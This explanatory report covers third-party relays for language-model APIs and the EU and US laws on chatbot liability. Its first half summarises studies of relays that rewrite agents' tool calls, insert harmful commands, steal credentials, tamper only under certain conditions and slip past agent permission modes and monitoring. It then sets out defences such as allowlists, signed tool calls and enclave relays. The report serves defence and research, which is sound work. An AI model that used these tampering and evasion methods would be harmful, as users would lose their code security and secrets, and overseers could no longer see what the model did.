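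Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, ran a relay to test what a programmer would notice. The relay weakened the security of code that five models had written for a set of programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the planted weakness, because the tests checked only whether the code worked. On real bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, the altered code failed a hidden security test in 69% of attempts, compared with about 10% without tampering. These figures do not measure how often such attacks happen.

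Training a model to be cautious doesn't protect against a command that a relay adds after the model has answered. Claude may refuse to write malware, but a malicious relay can add a harmful command to Claude's reply without asking Claude to write it. The developer's monitoring also misses the command, because the reply was harmless when it left the developer's servers. When the agent reports the result, the relay can edit that report too, removing anything that might alert the model.

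Luo and colleagues compared this kind of tampering with prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model hostile instructions. In one set of agent tests, direct prompt injection succeeded on 42.6% of tasks, compared with 89.1% for rewriting the reply. The researchers note that the comparison is uneven because only prompt injection has to get past the model's training.

### The audit of 428 relays

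The main evidence that relays do this to real customers is the study *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers bought access to 28 relays from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and Shopify, and collected 400 free relays from public online communities.

The researchers opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent in an isolated test environment. The agent worked on programming tasks that led it to run commands, install packages and edit files. The researchers ran every tool call the relay returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a relay as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or software package.

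Nine relays, one paid and eight free, rewrote what an AI agent was told to do. The researchers also sent planted secrets through the relays, including login keys for Amazon's cloud whose use they could detect. Someone later used the keys sent through 17 of the free relays. At another free relay, someone emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

Two of the free relays tampered only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other tampered when an agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without asking for approval. A customer who tried either relay with a few sample requests would have seen nothing wrong.

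The study doesn't show that paid relays are safer than free ones. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, finding one malicious relay among 28 paid ones would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. None of the 28 misused a planted credential, but there would be about a 30% chance of that result even if paid relays misused credentials as often as free ones.

The results also don't cover the whole market. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source programs. The study left out relays that companies run for their own staff. Even among the relays it covered, the counts of malicious ones are probably too low. Some may have tampered only under conditions that the tests didn't reproduce, and the tests would have missed an operator who copied a secret without using it. A malicious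 result also doesn't always show which relay was responsible, since a second relay further along could have done the tampering.

### How honest relays become dangerous

An honest relay operator can expose customers' conversations by unknowingly buying access from a dishonest supplier. To test this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens through the key, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell whether a relay operator or somebody else had used the key, but an attacker could leak a key in the same way to read other people's work.

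The researchers also set up decoy relays with weak passwords or known security flaws, on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. These received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, many of them probably automated scans. Other operators then began routing their customers' traffic through the decoys, which the customers had no way to see. This traffic came to about 2 billion tokens and included 440 Codex sessions and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker in the researchers' place could have run commands on those customers' machines.

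Companies that run their own relay avoid resellers but still depend on the relay's software. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular open-source relay program, and the code could access every request and response on affected systems. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks software into installing the wrong package, while *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* traces it to a stolen publishing credential. In August 2026, LiteLLM released a fix for a separate flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send the keys it uses to access model developers' services to an address the user chose.

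### Why the 20-relay study found no tampering

Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 replies from their 20 relays for malicious additions and confirmed none. That result is compatible with the larger audit. If 9 in 428 relays tamper with tool calls, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time.

The two studies also sampled different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues left out many Chinese services and sent all their requests from the United States, while Liu and colleagues looked mainly at free relays and Chinese marketplaces.

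Wu and colleagues also tested differently. They sent standalone questions about code and software installation, with no planted secrets or long conversations, and didn't run any of the returned commands. These tests would not have triggered the relay that acted only when an unsupervised agent was working on a Rust or Go project. Their result is mildly reassuring about simple requests to relays like the ones they chose, but it is weak evidence about agents.

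### What customers can block or detect

Coding agents' own permission settings failed against tampering relays. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, inserted 400 malicious tool calls into each of three programming tasks. They tested ten configurations of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and none blocked any of the calls. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, so calls that the relay added still ran. Some configurations had a model review each action, but the review requests went through the same relay.

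The researchers left out settings in which a person approves each step. A person there can still refuse a strange command, so it makes sense to keep approval on when using someone else's relay.

Customers can also add their own checks. An allowlist permits only commands that use approved websites and software packages. Anomaly screening flags unusual tool calls, and a separate model can review each call before it runs.

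| Check | Tested by | Malicious calls stopped or flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues | 100% | 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Allowlist, against an attacker who plans for it | Liu and colleagues | 0% | Not reported |
| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31–44% | 30–44% of everything blocked |
| Anomaly screening | Liu and colleagues | 89% of plain attacks, about 50% of disguised ones | 6.7% of harmless calls |
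| Review by a separate model | Fu and colleagues | 39–64% | 9–53% of everything blocked |

The allowlist did much better in the first study because Liu and colleagues' samples all fetched something from an unapproved website or installed an unapproved package, which is what an allowlist checks for. Many of Fu and colleagues' samples instead edited a file or introduced a bug, which often gives an allowlist nothing to check. The lower figures are a better guide to what a customer should expect, although neither study used attacks collected from real relays.

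Anomaly screening would raise about 67 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless tool calls. When Liu and colleagues tuned it to raise only ten, it caught 43.5% of the plain attacks and almost none of those that swapped one software package for another. Luo and colleagues tested filters that look for suspicious content. The best filter caught only 30% of the altered code when set to flag 5% of harmless code, because the altered code was valid and looked plausible.

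The separate reviewer worked partly because Fu and colleagues connected it directly to the official API. A customer who uses a relay because the developer doesn't serve their country may not have that option.

After an incident, logs of each request and reply show which sessions and credentials passed through a bad relay, though they can't stop the attack itself. The record for each request and its reply takes up about 1.26 kilobytes. Running the agent in an isolated environment limits what a malicious command can reach.

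None of these checks stops a relay from copying secrets, because the relay reads them before any reply comes back. Customers can keep passwords out of the files and messages the agent handles, give each credential as few permissions as possible, and replace any credentials that have passed through a relay they no longer trust.

### Replies signed by the model developer

Liu and colleagues argue that the model developer should digitally sign the model's tool calls. A digital signature is a code that only the developer can produce but anyone can check, so an agent could reject any call that a relay had changed. Email services already use a similar system, but the researchers knew of no major developer that signed tool calls when they published their study.

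Honest relays often reorder the parts of a reply or change its spacing, and either would break a signature on the whole text. Luo and colleagues' system, sign-c, therefore signs only the parts that determine what the agent does, mainly the name, arguments and order of the tool calls. It puts them into a standard form first, so harmless reformatting doesn't invalidate the signature. A small program on the customer's computer checks the signature before the agent acts.

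That program must already be set to require the developer's signature on replies, or a relay could remove the signature undetected. It also needs the developer's verification key from a source the relay doesn't control. This could be a problem for customers who download their software from the reseller that sells them access.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered call and none of 694 genuine replies. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 18 seconds, so the delay is not a good reason for developers to avoid using it. However, the tests did not cover replies that arrive piece by piece, which is how coding agents often receive them.

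Sign-c does not sign ordinary text, so a relay could still change the advice a health app gives or remove a helpline number from a reply to a teenager. Signatures also don't stop the relay from reading secrets in the messages. Sign-c can encrypt messages to prevent this, but the developer must run a matching system at its end.

### Relays sealed in attested hardware

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose a defence that works without the model developer's help. Their relay, AEGIS, decrypts conversations only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the owner's other software can't read or change. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program running there. The customer's software compares that program with a version that the customer or somebody they trust has checked, and sends nothing unless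 they match. The relay's operator can still bill the customer and choose which account to use, but sees only encrypted text.

AEGIS blocked every kind of tampering and theft that Liu and colleagues had described. A short request took 5.7 milliseconds longer than without a relay, and the enclave accounted for only 2 of those milliseconds. The delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. Opening a protected session took another 12 milliseconds.

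An attestation proves which program is running but doesn't show that the program can be trusted, so somebody still has to read the code. The part that handles conversations is only 851 lines long. When the researchers planted ten faults in test code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but ten faults are too few to show that an AI agent would catch a carefully hidden one.

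The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. Hardware flaws could expose more. AEGIS also protects only its own part of the route, so if it forwards requests to OpenRouter, as it did in some of the tests, OpenRouter can read them.

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS for an operator that owns its accounts with model developers, such as a company running a relay for its own programmers. A reseller who steals credentials has no reason to install it, and customers who chose a relay for its low price may not insist on it.

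## How European Union law divides the duties

Suppose a twelve-person company in Lyon sells a companion chatbot through the App Store and Google Play. It buys access to OpenAI's model through the official API, writes the character's system prompt and takes in €2 million a year. Three EU laws determine most of what its users are owed. The AI Act sets rules for AI models and systems, the Product Liability Directive governs who pays when a product injures someone, and the Digital Services Act covers the stores.

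The AI Act has taken effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The amendment added bans, and it postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Who carries it here | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
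| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Lyon company | 2 August 2026, including for older apps |
| Marking generated content so that software can detect it | Lyon company | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older apps |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Lyon company | 2 December 2026 |
| New product liability rules | Lyon company and OpenAI | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
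| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as grading students | Nobody, unless the app has such a use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys | Nobody, unless the chatbot goes into such a product | 2 August 2028 |

### Provider of a system, provider of a model

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the product built on it. Its definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many applications. A provider develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

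OpenAI is the provider of the model. The Lyon company is the provider of an AI system, because it combines the model with a prompt, a memory and an interface and sells the result under its own name. People who chat with the companion at home are not deployers, but a care home that offered it to residents would be.

Writing the system prompt helps create the system but doesn't change the model OpenAI trained. Fine-tuning changes a model through extra training, but even that rarely makes an app maker the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only when the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the app maker's own training would have to use more than 10²⁵, which is far beyond a twelve-person company. An app maker that did pass the threshold would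 have a model provider's duties only for its modification.

The threshold spares small companies much paperwork, but it measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If the Lyon company did this, it would still be responsible for its app, but it would not have to document the altered model as a new one.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer keeps the duties for its model when others build on it, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. An app maker that brings such an excluded model into the EU anyway takes on those duties.

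The definition of a provider is less clear when a company has someone else build its app. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the phrase "have an AI system developed" doesn't specify how much control a company needs over outsourced work to count as the provider. That question could arise when a company buys a finished companion app and adds its own logo.

### What OpenAI has to tell the app maker

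Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model developer to give documentation to companies that want to build on its model. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, its acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

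This list doesn't specifically require safety test results. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that is very likely a limitation a companion app's maker needs to know about. The documentation describes the model OpenAI sells, so it is little help to an app maker whose relay has substituted another model.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

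Article 50 requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are talking to AI. In this example, the Lyon company has that duty, not OpenAI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to meet the duty. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

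The notice must appear by the start of the first conversation. It is not enough to put a sentence in the terms of use, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state only that the app uses a large language model. An app that children may use needs wording that children can understand.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where people may form emotional attachments, such as with AI companions. The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks or seems confused about whether it is. A system prompt that tells the character to insist it is human would therefore break the rule as the Commission reads it.

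Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, but the Commission says they cannot rely on this exception when the audience includes children or other vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious. Its example is a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

Article 50 doesn't require the company to name the model. Consumer law may come closer, since it prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. An app that advertises GPT-5 but runs on a cheaper model would probably break that rule, though an app that never names its model might not.

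The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The maximum is therefore €60,000 for the Lyon company and €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

### The new ban on sexual deepfake tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The pet-portrait apps with hidden deepfake tools would fall under the ban because their purpose was to make such images.

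The ban can also apply to a provider that never intended this use. If the Lyon company lets its companion edit users' photos, it breaks the law if the app lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes. The European Union's 2026 amendments list possible safeguards, including trained refusals, careful prompt design, content filters and ways to report misuse.

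OpenAI controls the first of these and the app maker controls most of the others. But the ban applies to whoever markets the system, so the Lyon company cannot rely on the OpenAI model's refusals alone. It would have to test the finished app and retest it after changing the model.

### When the app becomes high-risk

A companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. That category covers listed uses, such as hiring and grading students, and AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products. The list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, which could cover a companion that tries to infer users' emotions from their voices but not one that guesses their mood from typed words.

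Toys are among the regulated products, but a talking bear is high-risk only if its AI is a safety component (or is itself the regulated product) and the toy requires an outside safety assessment. The 2026 amendments' definition of a safety component excludes AI that serves only for assistance or convenience, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot that tells a child how to light a match has "failed" in this sense.

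Article 25 sets out who is responsible when a high-risk system passes from one company to another. If the Lyon company buys a finished exam-grading system and sells it under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties, though the two companies can agree to divide them differently. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to grade exams.

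The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but the amended article requires it to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model's developer, to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will give.

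Under these rules, an app maker would get much more information than it gets for an ordinary chatbot. But they are in the postponed part of the Act, so they don't apply yet.

### Different regulators for similar chatbots

The authority that supervises a chatbot depends on who trained its model. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the model. That includes ChatGPT and would include Talkie, which MiniMax ran through a subsidiary. National authorities supervise the Lyon company's app, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on the model inside it.

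If the companion gave dangerous advice, a French authority could examine the prompt and the app, but it would need the Commission's help to investigate OpenAI's training. Dividing authority this way makes sense when the fault is clearly in one place, but in Kumma's case it was not.

### Who pays when a chatbot injures someone

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation without proving that a company was careless. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software.

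The directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the old law continued to cover those marketed before that date. Neither would have covered a product marketed on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the start to "after 8 December". Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December.

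If the companion was on sale before then, the old law still covers it. Courts may have to decide whether a later version with a different model counts as a new product.

Suppose instead that the Lyon company launches in January 2027, and a user suffers a psychological injury after the companion encourages a delusion for weeks. The company is the manufacturer. A company that has someone else build the app and sells it under its own brand is also a manufacturer, so adding a logo to a finished companion app makes that company fully liable. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble expressly treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

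OpenAI would probably count as the maker of a component. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work, which seems to fit a model reached through an API. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the user could claim the full amount from either company, and the two could then divide the compensation between themselves.

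OpenAI can avoid liability if it proves that the app's design or the app maker's instructions caused the defect. A system prompt telling the character to agree with everything the user believes would be strong evidence for that defence. OpenAI's contract with the app maker would not shield it, because companies cannot limit by contract what they owe the injured person.

The user still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Once the claim looks plausible, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the system prompt and chat logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical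 complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the cause was software still under their control, including an update. The Lyon company would therefore remain responsible if it launched a safe companion and later switched to a worse model.

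The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover the exposure of private conversations by itself, so people affected by a leak like Codeway's would usually have to rely on data protection law. It also wouldn't entitle anyone to a refund for an overpriced subscription to a ChatGPT lookalike.

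### When the manufacturer is outside the EU

If the app maker were in Hong Kong instead of Lyon, an injured user could also claim from its EU importer or authorised representative. If neither exists, the directive lets the user claim from companies that store, pack or ship the product, but a downloaded app may have none of these.

An app store can then become liable, but only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified, the user asks the store to name one, and the store fails to do so within a month. Naming a developer in Hong Kong does not appear to be enough under the directive's wording.

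The store must also present the app in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the store, or someone under its control, supplied it. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* describes this as the basis on which platforms can be liable. Apple takes the payment and tells customers that it reviews every app, which might support a claim on this basis. But the listing names the developer, and most people know that Apple doesn't make the apps it sells. A court could avoid the question of presentation by treating the store as an ordinary distributor, but it is unclear whether a store that sells on a developer's behalf is one.

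### The stores under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act generally protects a store from liability for illegal listings it doesn't know about. It also prevents governments from requiring stores to monitor everything they list. In return, stores have to identify sellers, respond to notices and, if they are very large, manage the risks their services create.

Before a business can sell to consumers through an app store in the EU, the store must obtain its name, address, phone number, email address, payment account details and proof of identity. The store must make its best efforts to check that these are reliable and show customers the main contact details. If the business refuses to correct false details, the store must suspend it. These checks make it easier to find an app maker, but they don't reveal which relay or model its app uses. They are also weaker against operators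 who use other people's identities.

App stores must provide an easy way to report illegal content, including listings for illegal products. If a report makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis, the store is treated as knowing about it and can lose its protection from liability unless it acts quickly. Reporting is more useful against an impostor app that copies ChatGPT's name and icon than against a companion app that gives harmful advice after an hour of conversation, because the store can't easily tell from a report whether the companion app is illegal.

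When a store learns that a business has sold an illegal product or service through it, it must notify customers in the EU who bought it within the previous six months, if it has their contact details. It must tell them who the seller was and how to seek redress. If it can't reach everyone, it must publish the information. A store that removes a fake app that took people's money may therefore also have to inform the buyers.

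Apple's App Store and Google Play have further duties because each has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess at least once a year the risks their services pose, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

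The assessment must cover recommendations and advertising as well as the apps themselves. It should therefore include the search suggestions and adverts that led people to "nudify" apps. These duties are best suited to repeated failures, because a store can remove every reported app while its search system still promotes new ones.

The Commission has already used these powers to question the stores. In September 2025 it asked Apple and Google how they deal with financial scams, including fake banking apps. The next month it asked how they keep children away from illegal or harmful apps, and mentioned "nudify" tools. These requests for information are an early step and do not mean the Commission has found a breach.

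### Where the laws leave gaps

The laws handle an anonymous reseller fairly well as long as the app maker can be found and sued. A user injured by the Lyon company's app doesn't have to find the relay it uses, because the company is liable for its product even if a third party contributed to the harm.

Secret model substitution complicates this. The directive makes manufacturers responsible for components they authorise, but the company authorised GPT-5 and the relay sent a cheaper model. The company could argue that the substitution happened after launch and outside its control. The user could reply that the company chose the relay and could have stopped using it at any time. The directive doesn't clearly settle this, but the user's argument seems stronger when the relay was suspiciously cheap.

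If the app maker is also anonymous and abroad, the user may have nobody to claim from. The AI Act applies to foreign providers if their systems' output is used in the EU, but authorities can't collect fines from a provider they can't find. The directive allows member states to compensate victims through public or industry schemes in such cases, but doesn't require them to.

The maker of an ordinary companion app can be easy to find and still have few duties to protect users before anyone is hurt. The AI Act doesn't class the app as high-risk, so it doesn't specifically require an age check, a crisis helpline or tests of long conversations. The Act does ban systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a companion designed to keep lonely children talking, but an authority would have to prove the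 distortion and the likely harm. The ban might not cover a carelessly designed app, and the threat of a liability claim may then be the maker's strongest legal reason to add safeguards.

When an impostor's app uses ChatGPT's name but not its model, OpenAI has no duties under the AI Act for that app and no product liability for the harm it causes, because OpenAI neither made the app nor put it on the market. Holding OpenAI liable for a stranger's app would be unfair, but without that liability users have a claim only against the impostor and, in limited cases, the app store.

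## How American law divides the duties

No single American law sets out what the Lyon company would owe users if it also offered its companion chatbot in the United States. State chatbot laws regulate the company that offers the bot. Product liability law may also apply to the model's developer, and consumer protection law punishes false claims about a product. Federal law broadly protects app stores from lawsuits over other companies' apps, though some states now require them to check or pass on users' ages.

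| Source of responsibility | Who carries it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Company offering a companion chatbot | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's Adam's Law | Company offering a companion chatbot | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |
| New York's companion law | Company offering a companion chatbot | In force since 5 November 2025 |
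| Product liability | App maker, possibly the model developer | Long established, but unsettled for AI models |
| Federal rules on deception and impersonation | Whoever misleads customers | In force |
| Texas's app store law | App store and app maker | Supreme Court declined to block it in July 2026 while litigation continued |

### California's duties for operators

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes some narrower tools and bots used only for customer service.

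The duties fall on the operator, who is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The Lyon company would be an operator even though it is in France. OpenAI would not be one for this app, because it only supplies the model, but it may be one for ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

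An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

An operator that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An app maker that never asks its users' ages can avoid most of these duties because it doesn't know which users are minors.

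Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

SB 243 places no duties on a company that only supplies the model, so it doesn't require OpenAI to check its customers' crisis protocols, describe the model's weaknesses to them or warn them when the model's behaviour changes. The Lyon company could build its protocol partly on the model's trained responses, but it, not OpenAI, would be breaking the law if those responses failed. From July 2027 it must also report each year how many crisis referrals it issued, so it will need its own way of recognising them.

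A court would probably apply the duty to run a crisis protocol to the company behind the app, not to the app store. The definition of an operator, read literally, might include the store because it also makes the chatbot available, but a store can't run a crisis protocol for conversations it never sees.

### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with a much stricter law, SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

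Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so an app maker will no longer benefit from not asking how old its users are.

The bill, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults for children that only a parent can change. By default, the chatbot may not carry memories between conversations, send push notifications, or talk for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. The memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human, using excessive flattery or encouraging self-harm. These rules limit what an app maker can put in a system prompt, including instructions a model might otherwise follow.

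The time limits alone would not have prevented Kumma's explicit conversations, which took place in sessions of up to an hour. The rule against obscene content would have mattered more.

When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it can meet its initial duty by notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's or by giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. That choice makes the duty more flexible than the one Lecher reports, which is to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An operator that chooses the crisis line must still notify a parent as soon as practicable if it knows that the child has died or engaged in serious self-harm because of the conversations.

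Operators that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one. Switching from GPT-4o to another company's model would probably count as a substantial change. But a model can also change under the same API name, as Kirgis and colleagues found with ChatGPT-5. The operator may then need to do a new assessment, even though the law doesn't require the model's developer to tell the operator about the change.

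*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes this law as the only one in America that requires both risk assessments and independent child safety audits for companion chatbots. The first audits are due by January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. OpenAI would need an audit if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, but the Lyon company would not, and a small toymaker probably wouldn't either.

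The penalties could still hurt a small company. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If the Lyon company negligently broke one rule for 300 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 million, most of its annual revenue.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue the operator. Financial losses count only if they exceed $1,000, and emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to public authorities.

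SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new safeguards don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California would have no break reminders or sexual-content rules specifically for children using companion chatbots, unless the other chatbot law signed the same day as SB 1119 covers that period.

### New York and the other states

New York's law requires a notice at the start of a session and every three hours telling users of any age that they are talking to AI. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

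New York defines a companion a little more narrowly than California does. Its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user and start conversations unprompted, while California's does not, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A toy that wipes its memory after each question, as Miko 3 did in its ordinary mode, might fall outside both laws because it may not be able to sustain a relationship.

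Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists those in California, New York and Hawaii as already in effect and the other nine as taking effect in 2027. Some go further than California. Connecticut, for example, will forbid companies from offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, so an app maker there would need to know a good deal about the model it was buying. Oregon and Washington will let individuals sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

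Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Chatbot laws* that all twelve laws put responsibility on whoever makes the chatbot available, regardless of whose model it uses. An injured user therefore has a clear company to blame, if they can find it.

Federal policy could weaken these laws. According to the ABA Journal, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at curbing state AI regulation and created a litigation task force in the Justice Department. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

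### Laws that reach model developers and toymakers

A few state laws apply to model developers, but they have little effect on ordinary wrappers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, rather than harms such as a chatbot flattering a lonely teenager.

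Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or violence. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to an app maker would rarely have that intent, even if it chose its customers carelessly.

California's AB 316 may matter more in court. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both the model developer and the app maker, but each can still argue that the other caused the harm.

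A toymaker can be an operator under California's chatbot laws. The laws exempt stand-alone voice assistants, but only those that neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir a user's emotions. A bear sold as a child's friend would probably not qualify, so its maker, FoloToy, would have to provide the safeguards rather than OpenAI.

### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a company further up the chain could be liable. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that Character Technologies ran on its own model.

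Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on an earlier language model called LaMDA, and Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the model behind Character.AI. Google later supplied the start-up with cloud computing. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model, and it rehired the founders.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let claims against Google proceed. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), sets out two ways in which the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product:

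- The component is itself defective and causes the harm.
- The component's maker plays a substantial part in building it into the product, and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

Judge Conway found that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if, as Garcia alleged, it had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of the Character.AI app and supplied computing that the app could not exist without. Showing only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

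Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models and to cloud services that Google had tailored to the start-up's needs. Conway contrasted those cloud services with the services at issue in an earlier case about terrorists' use of Twitter, which Twitter had offered to everyone.

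Google strongly disagreed with the decision. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any component of the app.

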